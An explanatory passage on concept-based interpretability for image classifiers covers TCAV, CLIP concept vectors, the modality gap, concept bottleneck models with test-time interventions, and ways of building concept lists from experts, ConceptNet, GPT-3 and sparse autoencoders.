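# Explaining and editing image classifiers with named concepts from CLIP

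## Image classifiers, CLIP and named concepts

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species or types of skin lesion. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their answer through millions of unnamed numerical operations. Concept-based explanation tries to restate such a decision in words. A developer writes a concept list, a fixed set of visual properties or objects that a person can name ("striped", "yellow belly", "wheels"), and a method reports how each concept relates to the decision. In early work, people had to label images with the concepts first. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a vision-language model, meaning a model trained on images and text together. It made much of that labelling unnecessary because it places images and text in one vector space, where a picture can be compared directly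 with a phrase.

### From pixels to class scores

It helps to cut a classifier in two, as Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, do. The backbone takes in pixels and puts out an embedding, a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. A much smaller part then turns the embedding into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In the simplest case this second part is a single linear layer. It holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class $k$, and computes

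$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

where $z$ is the embedding and the dot means: multiply coordinate by coordinate, then add up.

A developer can also freeze a backbone trained for another purpose and fit only a new linear layer, called a linear probe, on its embeddings. The probe's accuracy measures how well a weighted sum of the embedding's entries can predict the classes. Because the probe uses no concepts, it is a natural baseline for the accuracy of methods that do.

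Although the last layer is simple, a developer can't count on explaining a prediction by reading the embedding's coordinates. If coordinate 212 stood for stripes, its weight in the "zebra" score would show how much stripes matter for that class. Some coordinates in real networks do respond to something recognisable, but training doesn't require them to. If we rotate all of a classifier's embeddings in the same way and apply the matching rotation to the last layer's weights, every class score stays the same, but each coordinate becomes a blend of the old ones.

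One common version of CLIP also has only 512 coordinates, far fewer than the number of visual properties people have names for. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual hypothesis about how a network can still represent so many concepts. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the embedding space, usually one that runs across many coordinates, and each embedding is a sum of a few such directions. A space with many dimensions has room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than it has coordinates, so many concepts can share the space with little interference. If this hypothesis is right, we should look for concept vectors, which are directions that each stand for one concept.

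### Where and what

Before concept vectors, the common way to explain an image classifier was the heat map (or saliency map), which colours each pixel by how much a slight change to it would change the score of a class. This shows where in the image the decision is sensitive, but not what the network detected there. A bright patch on a zebra's flank could mean that the network responded to stripes, to black and white, to fur, or to the outline of a four-legged animal.

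*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) adds two criticisms of heat maps. Each map describes a single picture, so drawing a conclusion about the class "cat" requires inspecting many maps. Users also can't choose a concept, such as ears, and test whether it matters.

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the right answer was approximately known. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture, and varied how often the word matched the class. They then tested the networks on pictures without words to see whether each network had relied on the word or on the rest of the picture. Fifty people recruited online looked at heat maps from two of these networks and rated how important the picture and the word had been. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50%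 for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The study is small and covers two heat-map methods of its day. It also tests heat maps through human readers, whereas Kim and colleagues compared their own method's scores directly with the known answer, so the comparison was not quite even. Still, this failure is to be expected because heat maps show only location.

### Concept activation vectors

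The method that Kim and colleagues proposed finds a concept vector from examples. For "striped" the steps are these:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. Neither set needs to come from the classifier's training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the vector that each image produces at some chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the vectors of the striped images from the others. Geometrically this is a flat boundary with most of the striped images on one side.
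4. Take the normal of the boundary, the vector at right angles to it that points to the striped side.

That normal is the concept activation vector. The further an embedding lies in its direction, the more the image resembles the striped examples. The embedding's projection on this vector can therefore serve as a concept score, a measure of how strongly the concept is present.

Kim and colleagues instead use the vector to nudge an image's activations a tiny step in the "striped" direction and see whether the score for "zebra" rises or falls. Formally, this is a directional derivative, the dot product of the concept vector with the gradient of the class score. The TCAV score, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", is the share of zebra pictures for which the class score rises. It covers a whole class with one number, and computing it leaves the network unchanged.

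Just 30 example images per concept were enough to find that "arms" mattered for the class "dumbbell", which agreed with an earlier finding that a network's generated images of dumbbells included an arm. But any two sets of images, even random ones, yield a boundary and therefore a vector. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and discarding any concept whose TCAV scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

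Their test filters out meaningless vectors, but it can't guarantee that a vector matches its label, because the vector picks up whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector learned from photographs of CEOs, pinstripes ranked highest because the vector had also picked up suits. Any set of examples can introduce unintended features like this, and somebody must also collect a set for every concept on the list.

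### CLIP and the text embedding as a concept vector

CLIP can produce the vector from a phrase. It consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that output vectors of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained them on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

The training task is to work out which text belongs to which image. Each step takes a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case), computes the similarity of every image to every text, and adjusts both encoders so that the $N$ true pairs score high and the $N^2 - N$ false ones score low. For image $i$ with embedding $x_i$, the model gives text $j$ with embedding $y_j$ the probability

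$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(\cos(x_i, y_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(x_i, y_k)/\tau)}$$

and the loss is large when the true text gets a low probability. The same loss applies in the other direction, from texts to images. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the probabilities react to differences in similarity. This is contrastive training: an image's own text has to beat the other texts in the batch.

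The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (same direction). Suppose a photograph of a zebra has the embedding $(2, 1, 2)$ and the phrase "a photo of a striped object" has $(2, 2, -1)$. The dot product is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot (-1) = 4$ and both vectors have length $\sqrt{9} = 3$, so the cosine similarity is $4/9$, or about 0.44.

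Radford and colleagues classify images without any training examples by embedding a phrase for each class and picking the class whose phrase is most similar to the image. They point out that this is a linear classifier in which each text embedding is the weight vector of its class, so the text encoder in effect writes the weights from a description. A text embedding can therefore serve as a concept vector, since the normal that Kim and colleagues fitted from striped and random photographs is also the weight vector of a linear classifier. CLIP's text encoder can produce a weight vector for "striped" from the word alone because training has already pulled images towards the texts that describe them.

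Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, use both routes. Where labelled images exist, they fit a linear separator on 50 pairs of images per concept. Where none exist, they use the text encoder's output for a word such as "stripes". Besides needing no labelled images, a word names the concept directly, whereas the method has to infer which of the many things in a photograph of a striped shirt is meant. Radford and colleagues give this difference as the likely reason why CLIP's classifier built from text matched, on average over 20 datasets, a linear probe trained on four labelled examples per class.

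The wording of the phrase matters because "crane" alone can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. Few of CLIP's training texts were single words, so a template such as "a photo of a …" also makes the input more like the training texts. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, this template alone raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5. Mangal and colleagues similarly write several captions that mention a concept and use the mean of the captions' embeddings as the concept's direction.

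Image embeddings contain information about the classes that the text vectors don't capture. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared text-made classifiers with linear probes on ImageNet, using identical image embeddings. For a small CLIP model, the text-made classifier was right 60% of the time and the linear probe 75%. For SigLIP2, a newer model of the same general design, the figures were 75% and 84%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warn that CLIP represents specialised concepts less reliably, such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in a mole.

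### Why a raw similarity is hard to read

In practice, CLIP's image–text similarities occupy a narrow band, so they can't be read on a scale where a value near 1 means "present" and one near 0 means "absent". In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to grade image captions and generally saw values between roughly 0 and 0.4, never a negative one. They multiply the similarity by 2.5 only to spread it over the range from 0 to 1.

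Part of the reason is that images and texts occupy separate regions of their shared embedding space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. Using 5,000 image-caption pairs, they found that the average image embedding and the average text embedding were 0.82 apart, in a space where every embedding has length 1. They also found that two CLIP image embeddings have an average similarity of 0.47. Given the range that Hessel and colleagues report, a photograph is typically closer to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption.

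The invented vectors above show how such a gap distorts the score. Suppose the third coordinate is 2 for every image and −1 for every text, whatever they depict, and "a photo of a dotted object" has the embedding $(2, -2, -1)$. Its similarity to the zebra photograph is 0, compared with 0.44 for "striped". The third coordinate lowers both scores by $2/9$, or about 0.22, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

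CLIP's training loss does not penalize an offset like this. Adding the same amount to every similarity in the formula for $p(j \mid i)$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The probabilities depend only on the differences between similarities, and small differences have a large effect. At CLIP's final temperature of 1/100, a text with similarity 0.28 gets about 95% of the probability when the only other text has similarity 0.25.

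Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it to both initialisation, which places the two encoders' outputs in different narrow cones, and contrastive training, which keeps the cones apart. A small model they trained from a starting gap of almost zero (0.04) ended with a gap of 0.75, while one with the usual initialisation ended at 1.30. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) attributes the gap to the contrastive objective itself, in which the pull between each true pair competes with the push from many false pairs. Other possible causes surveyed in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) include mismatched training pairs and insufficient training. The gap persists in newer models. On the image–caption dataset that Liang and colleagues used, Dhimoïla and colleagues measure a distance of 0.82 for CLIP and 1.05 for SigLIP2.

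Simple attempts to close the gap after training, such as shifting all text embeddings towards the images, have often lowered accuracy. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) explains that this may happen because a prediction depends on the order of the scores for one image, and a shift that brings the averages together can still change that order. Dhimoïla and colleagues report more success with decomposing embeddings into learned directions and removing those that are active only for images or only for texts. They find that this collapses the gap without harming performance. Even then, there is no settled score at which a concept counts as present.

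It is safer to compare similarities than to judge one by itself. Mangal and colleagues treat a concept as present in an image when its similarity to the image is higher than those of a set of concepts that are irrelevant there. For example, they check whether an image is more similar to "wheels" than to "ears".

### What a concept list is for

A developer with a list of concepts and a way to score images on them can build a new classifier on the scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues project each embedding on the concept vectors and train a sparse linear layer, the class layer, on the resulting scores. This produces a concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 with human-labelled concepts. The explanation is built into the model because the class layer receives only the concept scores, but this doesn't guarantee that each score tracks the concept it is named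 after.

An existing classifier computes its predictions without the list of concepts, so describing it with concepts requires a different method. TCAV uses concept vectors inside the network, while Mangal and colleagues use CLIP. They fit an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that brings the classifier's embeddings as close as possible to CLIP's embeddings of the same images, and compare the mapped embeddings with concept phrases. A developer can then check, for example, that "wheels" outscores "ears" whenever the classifier predicts "truck". Unlike a bottleneck model's description, this one can be wrong because the map is inaccurate or because the prediction doesn't use a concept that is detectable in the embedding.

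Editing changes a classifier's decisions, and it applies to both kinds of classifier. In a bottleneck model, an intervention corrects a concept score for one image and recomputes the prediction, whereas a global edit changes weights in the class layer, which alters the rule for every image. In an existing classifier, the link between named concepts and weights is less direct. Kim and colleagues used TCAV to test a network that grades diabetic eye disease. They found that its "mild" grade was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a later stage, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance. TCAV had identified the fault in terms she could recognise, but it gave her no way to correct it.

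## The concept bottleneck model of 2020

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the bottleneck design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and gave it the form that later work builds on. They wanted a radiologist to be able to ask whether a network would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur. She can't test this directly on a network that goes straight from pixels to a grade, because it contains no number labelled "bone spur" that she could change. Some authors cite the work as "Koh and Liang (2020)", but it is a different paper from Koh and Liang's 2017 work on influence functions, which trace a prediction back to training examples.

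### Forerunners in 2009

The idea of predicting through named properties was already eleven years old. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, built a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for properties such as age, hair colour and glasses, each on at least 500 faces with the property and 500 without. A final classifier compared the two photographs using only their scores for these 65 properties. On a public benchmark of everyday face photographs, the system made about 24% fewer errors than the best earlier method. The main obstacle in training was labelling. Kumar and colleagues paid online workers to label the faces and kept only the labels on which three workers agreed. They collected over 125,000 such labels in a month for less than $5,000.

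They also tried scores that don't correspond to a word, such as how closely a person's nose resembles that of one of 60 reference people. These scores reduced errors by 26%, and combining them with the named attributes reduced errors by 32%, so the named attributes had evidently left out useful information. Some of what identifies a face is hard to put into a short phrase, which is a problem for any method that relies on a concept list.

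Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used attributes to recognise animals for which their system had no training images. They assembled over 30,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and paired them with an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each kind. Such a system can learn "striped" from tigers and then recognise a zebra from the zebra's row in the table. The table describes kinds of animal, not individual photographs, and the bird experiment below uses a similar simplification.

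Neural networks trained to predict classes directly from pixels soon became more accurate than these systems. Koh and colleagues write that this made it seem as if developers had to choose between accuracy and an explanation in concepts. They tested whether this choice was still necessary when the concepts were built into a modern network.

### The model and three ways to train it

Each training example has three parts: an image $x$, a vector $c$ of $k$ concept values that people have assigned to it, and the target $y$, such as a species or a disease grade. The model is

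$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

where $g$ turns the image into $k$ concept scores, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and $f$ turns those scores into the prediction. Here $g$ is a backbone with one extra output per concept, and $f$ is the class layer, although it need not be linear. To convert an ordinary network, a developer resizes one of its layers to $k$ neurons and adds a loss that pulls each neuron towards its concept. The model needs human concept labels only during training. Afterwards it predicts the concepts itself.

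Let $L_Y$ measure the error in the target and $L_{C_j}$ the error in concept $j$, and let $i$ index the training examples. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes.

1. The independent scheme trains the two parts separately. It chooses $g$ to minimise $\sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)})$ and $f$ to minimise $\sum_i L_Y(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)})$. So $f$ learns from the true concept values, although in use it receives predicted ones.
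2. The sequential scheme trains $g$ in the same way, freezes it, and then chooses $f$ to minimise $\sum_i L_Y(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)})$. Now $f$ learns from predicted values and can give less weight to a concept that $g$ often gets wrong.
3. The joint scheme trains both parts at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

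The number $\lambda$ weights concept errors relative to target errors. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the concept labels lose their influence and we get a standard model. As it grows without limit, we get the sequential scheme, where the concepts take full priority. In between, training can shift a concept score away from its label if that improves the final prediction enough.

This freedom is one way leakage can arise. Leakage means that a concept score carries information about the class that is outside the named concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) responds with a modified design that also predicts each neuron's value from its concept alone.

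### Knee x-rays and bird photographs

The first task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of the severity of knee arthritis that radiologists assign from an x-ray. The dataset has 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, and each data point is one knee at one visit. The ten concepts describe bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space at different places in the knee. This task suits a bottleneck unusually well because radiologists use these same signs to decide the grade.

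The data came with 18 clinical concepts besides the grade, and Koh and colleagues removed eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training data. The network had too few positive examples to learn them, and including them made its grade predictions less accurate. Radiologists had skipped most of the concepts for patients who never showed clear signs of arthritis, so those values were filled in as zero. With these zeros, the two lowest grades were mostly indistinguishable, so Koh's team merged them, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

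The second task is to identify birds in the Caltech-UCSD dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The photographs have labels for 312 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. Each label came from a single online worker who was not a bird expert, and workers disagreed about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues replaced these labels with a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow counted as having them. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

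The vote removes noise, but it also gives every bird of a species identical concept labels. Males and females of many species look different, as do young and adult birds, and some photographs don't show the wing at all. Because the labels depend only on species, a network could score well on "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak. Later researchers investigated this possibility by checking which parts of an image the concept neurons respond to. The x-ray labels avoid this problem because radiologists labelled each knee individually, and two knees with the same grade can have different signs.

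### What the bottleneck costs

The table gives Koh and colleagues' results on held-out images. The x-ray columns show root mean square error, which for the grade is in steps of the four-level scale. The bird columns show the share of wrong answers. A standard model doesn't output concept scores, so its concept errors come from a linear probe trained to predict each concept from the network's internal activations.

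| Model | X-ray grade | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.093 (probe) |

The bottleneck did not increase error on x-rays, and two of the three schemes did slightly better than the standard model. On birds, however, the joint model was wrong on 19.9% of photographs and the independent model on 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for the standard model. Koh and colleagues describe the accuracies as comparable overall, which is fair for the joint model but generous to the independent one, which made over a third more errors than the standard model.

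The paper also tests a multitask network, which predicts the concepts as a side task but doesn't use them to predict the species. It had the lowest error on birds, 16.2%. So training on the concept labels helped, but forcing the prediction to go through the concepts reduced accuracy. However, changing a concept score in the multitask network has no effect on the predicted species, so users can't correct the prediction by editing concepts.

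The concept errors matter when choosing between building a bottleneck and explaining an existing network. Linear probes on an existing network, which work like the concept vectors of Kim and colleagues, were wrong about 9% of the time on birds, against about 3% for the bottleneck models. Both figures make the models look more accurate than they are, because a typical attribute is present in only about one case in ten, so always answering "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The F1 score, which gives no credit for correct "absent" answers, was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck. This gap is expected, since the bottleneck was trained on the concepts and the probed network was not. But a TCAV-style explanation needs the concept to be recoverable from the network, and on these tasks it was only partly recoverable.

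The bottleneck also saved training data on the x-ray task, where a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the examples matched the standard model trained on all of them. Birds showed no comparable gain. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from linear regression. Suppose an input has $d$ independent, normally distributed entries. Its $k$ concepts are linear functions of the input plus noise of variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the target is a linear function of the concepts plus noise of variance $\sigma_Y^2$. Call a model's excess error the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Write $r$ for $\sigma_C^2/\sigma_Y^2$, the concept noise relative to the target noise. With more and more training examples, they show that

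$$\frac{\text{excess error, independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error, standard model}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

If there are a tenth as many concepts as input entries and $r$ is also a tenth, the bound is $(0.1 + 0.1)/1.1$, or about 0.18. The bottleneck does better because it learns only $k$ weights from the noisy target and the rest from the cleaner concept labels. If the concepts are much noisier than the target, the ratio approaches 1 and the advantage disappears. The calculation also assumes that the concepts contain all the information in the input about the target, which may not be true of a real concept list.

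### Test-time intervention

An intervention corrects a concept score for one image without changing the weights of $f$ or $g$. Suppose $f$ computes the grade as 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spur, and $g$ scores an x-ray 2 for narrowing and 1 for bone spur. The predicted grade is 1.8. If the radiologist sees that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image, she sets that score to 0 and the grade falls to 1.4.

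Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the predicted concepts with their true labels, starting with the concepts whose correction had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They take this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, since most of the concept labels came from a single radiologist. But no radiologist took part, and they say careful studies with people are needed to confirm this.

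The training scheme affected how well interventions worked. The independent model had slightly higher error than the others when no concepts were corrected, but the lowest error when all ten were. This makes sense because its $f$ had learned from true concept values, which interventions supply, while the other two had learned from predicted values.

A joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ did slightly worse after correction. Its concept scores had drifted from the labels, so the true values differed from the inputs $f$ had been trained on. The main joint model for birds used the same $\lambda$, and interventions did not improve its accuracy either.

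Models with similar accuracy before intervention could differ in accuracy after it. The x-ray models normally used a small three-layer network for $f$. When Koh and colleagues replaced it with a single linear layer, the task and concept accuracies stayed similar but interventions helped less, and they could not explain why. The result matters for later work because most CLIP-based bottlenecks use a linear class layer, whose weights are easy to read.

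In the sequential and joint models for birds, $f$ receives an unbounded score for each attribute, not a 0 or a 1, so a person who sees that the wing is black still has to choose a number to enter. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They corrected related attributes together, assuming that a person asked about wing colour would settle all the wing-colour attributes at once. They chose the groups in random order, and the independent and sequential models improved substantially only after several groups had been corrected. They suspect that the arbitrary percentiles partly explain why the joint model did not improve in the same way. A joint model whose $f$ received probabilities instead did improve with correction, but it started from a higher error, 22.4% compared with 19.9%.

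*Concept Bottleneck Models* calls the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and every bird is assumed to have the typical attributes of its species. The second assumption is more serious. Each corrected value is the typical one for the true species, even when the bird in the photograph looks different, so a correction can reveal information about the species that someone looking at the photograph could not have seen. To limit this, the experiments corrected only attributes of parts that were visible in the photograph.

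An intervention also shows only how the prediction depends on a number inside the model, not what causes what in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may go along with arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's score for swelling can make its arthritis grade more accurate, but making a patient's knee swell would not give them arthritis. A radiologist should therefore read "Without the narrowed joint space, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis" as a claim about the model, not about the disease.

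### Birds on new backgrounds

Image classifiers can learn to rely on the background when it correlates with the class. To test whether a bottleneck reduces this reliance, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto pictures of places. During training, each species had its own kind of place. All robins might appear against the sky, for example. They then shuffled the pairing for the test, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains instead.

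The standard model was wrong on 62.7% of the test images, and the independent and joint bottleneck models on 48.2%. The bottleneck models probably did better because many species share each concept. Black wings, for example, appear in training against many different backgrounds, so the background is little help in predicting them, even though it predicts the species perfectly. The bottleneck gave only partial protection, and concept errors were about 7%, roughly double those on ordinary photographs.

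This is a deliberately extreme test, and Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary concept list to make a model more robust. If a concept correlates with the background as strongly as the class does, a bottleneck has no advantage. Including "water" in the list, for example, would let the background directly influence the prediction.

### From human labels to CLIP

The main drawback Koh and colleagues name is that someone must label the training images with concepts. They also point out that the list of concepts may be incomplete, and that adding a direct connection from the image to the class would make up for missing concepts but make interventions less reliable. After someone corrects the value for "bone spur", the direct connection might still carry the network's own estimate of it.

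Later researchers used CLIP to remove the labelling while keeping the bottleneck. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, write their model as the same composition of $f$ and $g$, but they don't train $g$. Each concept score is the dot product of CLIP's image embedding with its embedding of a phrase, and a language model writes the phrases. They cite the cost of expert annotation as a reason. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a layer with one neuron per concept, but on CLIP's scores instead of human labels. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, whose concept vectors don't require labels on the training images, found that the 2020 model needed about 20 times as many annotations as their design to reach similar accuracy on birds.

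All three papers cite the ability to intervene as a strength of the 2020 model or its successors, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues extend it from single images to global edits of the class layer. But the change of labels also affects interventions. The independent scheme, which responded best to correction, requires true concept values to train $f$. The CLIP-based models instead use the sequential scheme, fixing the concept scores and then fitting $f$ to them. To correct a score, a person must also translate "present" into a CLIP similarity, which has no natural 0 or 1, much as Koh's team had to choose percentiles in the bird experiments.

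Human labels also let Koh and colleagues compare each concept score with a person's judgement on held-out images. They treat this concept accuracy as the evidence that an intervention is meaningful, but add that even high accuracy can mislead if the held-out images contain the same accidental associations as the training images. Without human labels, a developer can't compute concept accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues instead measure how closely each neuron's activations follow CLIP's scores on validation images, on a scale from −1 to 1, and discard concepts below 0.45. This can catch a neuron that failed to learn what CLIP computes, but if CLIP itself confuses a red belly with a reddish-brown one, a neuron that reproduces the confusion still passes.

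## Choosing and filtering the concept list

A concept bottleneck model can explain a decision only with the concepts on its list. The ImageNet model built by Oikarinen and colleagues has more than 4,500 concepts but still mistakes a barn spider for a European garden spider, because none of them distinguishes the two. The researchers expect the same problem with snakes, where two species may differ only in fine patterns that are hard to put into words.

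A cue missing from the concept list can also stay in the model under another concept's name. Suppose a list for recognising polar bears contains "white" but not "ice", and embeddings have two coordinates, the first for pale fur and the second for ice. Let the concept vector for "white" be $(0.8, 0.6)$, since ice is white too. A brown bear on an ice floe has the embedding $(0, 1)$ and scores 0.6 for "white", all of it from the ice. If the model then predicts "polar bear", the explanation will include "white", and a reader will think of the fur.

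An experiment in *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows signs of both effects. They built a bottleneck from common English words for Food-101, a benchmark of photographs of 101 dishes, then removed every word that can describe food. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 86.3%, and from 58.6% to 29.7% when the model had only one training image per dish. So the list does limit the model. But with the full training set, the model still classified most photographs correctly without food words, using a vocabulary that He and colleagues call unrelated to the task. If that description is accurate, most of the information about the food reached the class layer through words for other things.

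### Lists from experts and databases

Experts write the shortest lists. For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used eight signs from an existing dataset of labelled skin images, including pigment networks and the blue-whitish veil. Their class layer counted irregular streaks towards "malignant" and regular streaks towards "benign", in line with medical knowledge. A doctor can check all eight weights. With these eight concepts, the model performed almost as well as the original classifier on its own benchmark. For birds, they reused the 112 attributes of the 2020 experiments. However, every new task needs its own expert. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, add that such lists may not cover everything that matters.

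A developer can use an existing general list of concepts if none exists for the task. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 170 concepts from Broden, a dataset of images with labels for objects ("dog"), settings ("snow"), textures ("stripes") and image qualities ("blurriness"). Broden supplies example images for each concept, so a developer can learn the concept vectors once and use them for many tasks. But a general list can be too coarse for some tasks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the bottleneck lost more accuracy on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of tiny photographs in 100 classes, than on any of their other datasets. They suspect that the 170 concepts can't separate similar classes.

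A concept list can be built by looking up the class names in ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts in which labelled links connect words and phrases. Yuksekgonul and colleagues followed five kinds of link from each class name: what the thing has, what it is, what it is part of, what properties it has and what it is made of. For "cat" this yields whiskers, four legs and sharp claws. They collected 206 concepts for CIFAR-10 (ten classes of tiny photographs), 527 for CIFAR-100 and 822 for COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes in which the model had to recognise 20 kinds of object.

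ConceptNet can supply concepts only for class names it contains. Oikarinen and colleagues had to split "great white shark" into "great", "white" and "shark" and look up each word. The graph had no useful concepts for birds with names like "Groove billed Ani", and a model built on its concepts was right only 2% of the time. On their four other datasets, models using ConceptNet were at most about 1.5 percentage points less accurate than models using a list from a language model.

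### Lists from language models

Oikarinen and colleagues used GPT-3, a text-only language model from OpenAI, and gave it three prompts for every class:

- "List the most important features for recognizing something as a {class}:" For "scuba diver", the answers include flippers and a diving tank.
- "List the things most commonly seen around a {class}:" This prompt asks for surroundings, such as a gas station for a car.
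- "Give superclasses for the word {class}:" This yields broader categories, such as "vehicle".

Each prompt contains two worked examples, which stay the same for every dataset. The researchers ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers. For birds they used only the first prompt.

The second prompt is designed to bring in the background. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* that a class layer with access to every concept on a shared list may learn to recognise a tiger by the jungle. A developer who wants a classifier that ignores the background should leave "jungle" off the list, but one who wants to find out whether an existing classifier relies on the background needs to include it.

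Yang and colleagues collected far more raw material by having GPT-3 produce 500 sentences for each class. They used a second language model to split the sentences into short phrases, then deleted the class names from the phrases. They found that prompts need some care when a class name is ambiguous, since GPT-3 described birds when asked about the flower "bird of paradise".

Many of the answers describe things that a photograph can't show. He and colleagues give the example of the passionflower, for which a language model listed its sweet fragrance and the fact that it grows in parts of Africa. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports entries such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report" for skin lesions. CLIP still returns a similarity for these phrases, so the class layer can put weight on them. In He and colleagues'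 comparison of methods, the top three concepts for the polar bear included "very important bear" in Yang and colleagues' model and "a note from Santa" in another model with GPT-3 concepts.

Concept lists generated by a language model also vary from run to run. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated their ImageNet list, its size and the model's accuracy hardly changed, but the two models relied on partly different concepts for the same image and weighted the shared ones differently. A user therefore can't rely on accuracy to choose between the two explanations.

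### Lists of common words and discovered concepts

He and colleagues do not use a language model. They take the 10,000 most frequent English words and combine the adjectives and nouns among them into phrases such as "red apple" and "made of white fur", leaving out any that contain a class name. From 200,000 unlabelled photographs, they select the ones that CLIP places closest to each class name. They then find the five phrases nearest to each photograph and keep the 500 that appear most often for each class. Phrases that are never close to a photograph drop out, which removes many non-visual ones. Some of the remaining phrases still describe the background, such as "white enclosure", which is among the leading concepts for the polar bear.

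None of these lists takes account of what a particular classifier has learned, and the classifier may use a cue that nobody thought to list. De Santis and colleagues therefore look for concepts in the embeddings of a trained classifier first and name them afterwards. Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding $a$ as a vector $h$ with mostly zero entries and then rebuilds the embedding from it:

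$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top (a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^\top h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the constants $b_E$ and $b_D$ to make the average of $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$ as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the entries of $h$ and so pushes most of them to zero. If embeddings really are sums of a few concept directions and training succeeds, each entry of $h$ responds to one concept. Naming then takes four steps:

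1. Delete entries that are almost never active, as long as the classifier's predictions from the rebuilt embeddings stay nearly as good.
2. For each remaining entry, collect ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the second group closely resemble the first.
3. Give these images to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, and ask for a short name that isn't a class name.
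4. Merge names that mean practically the same, which here means a text similarity above 0.98.

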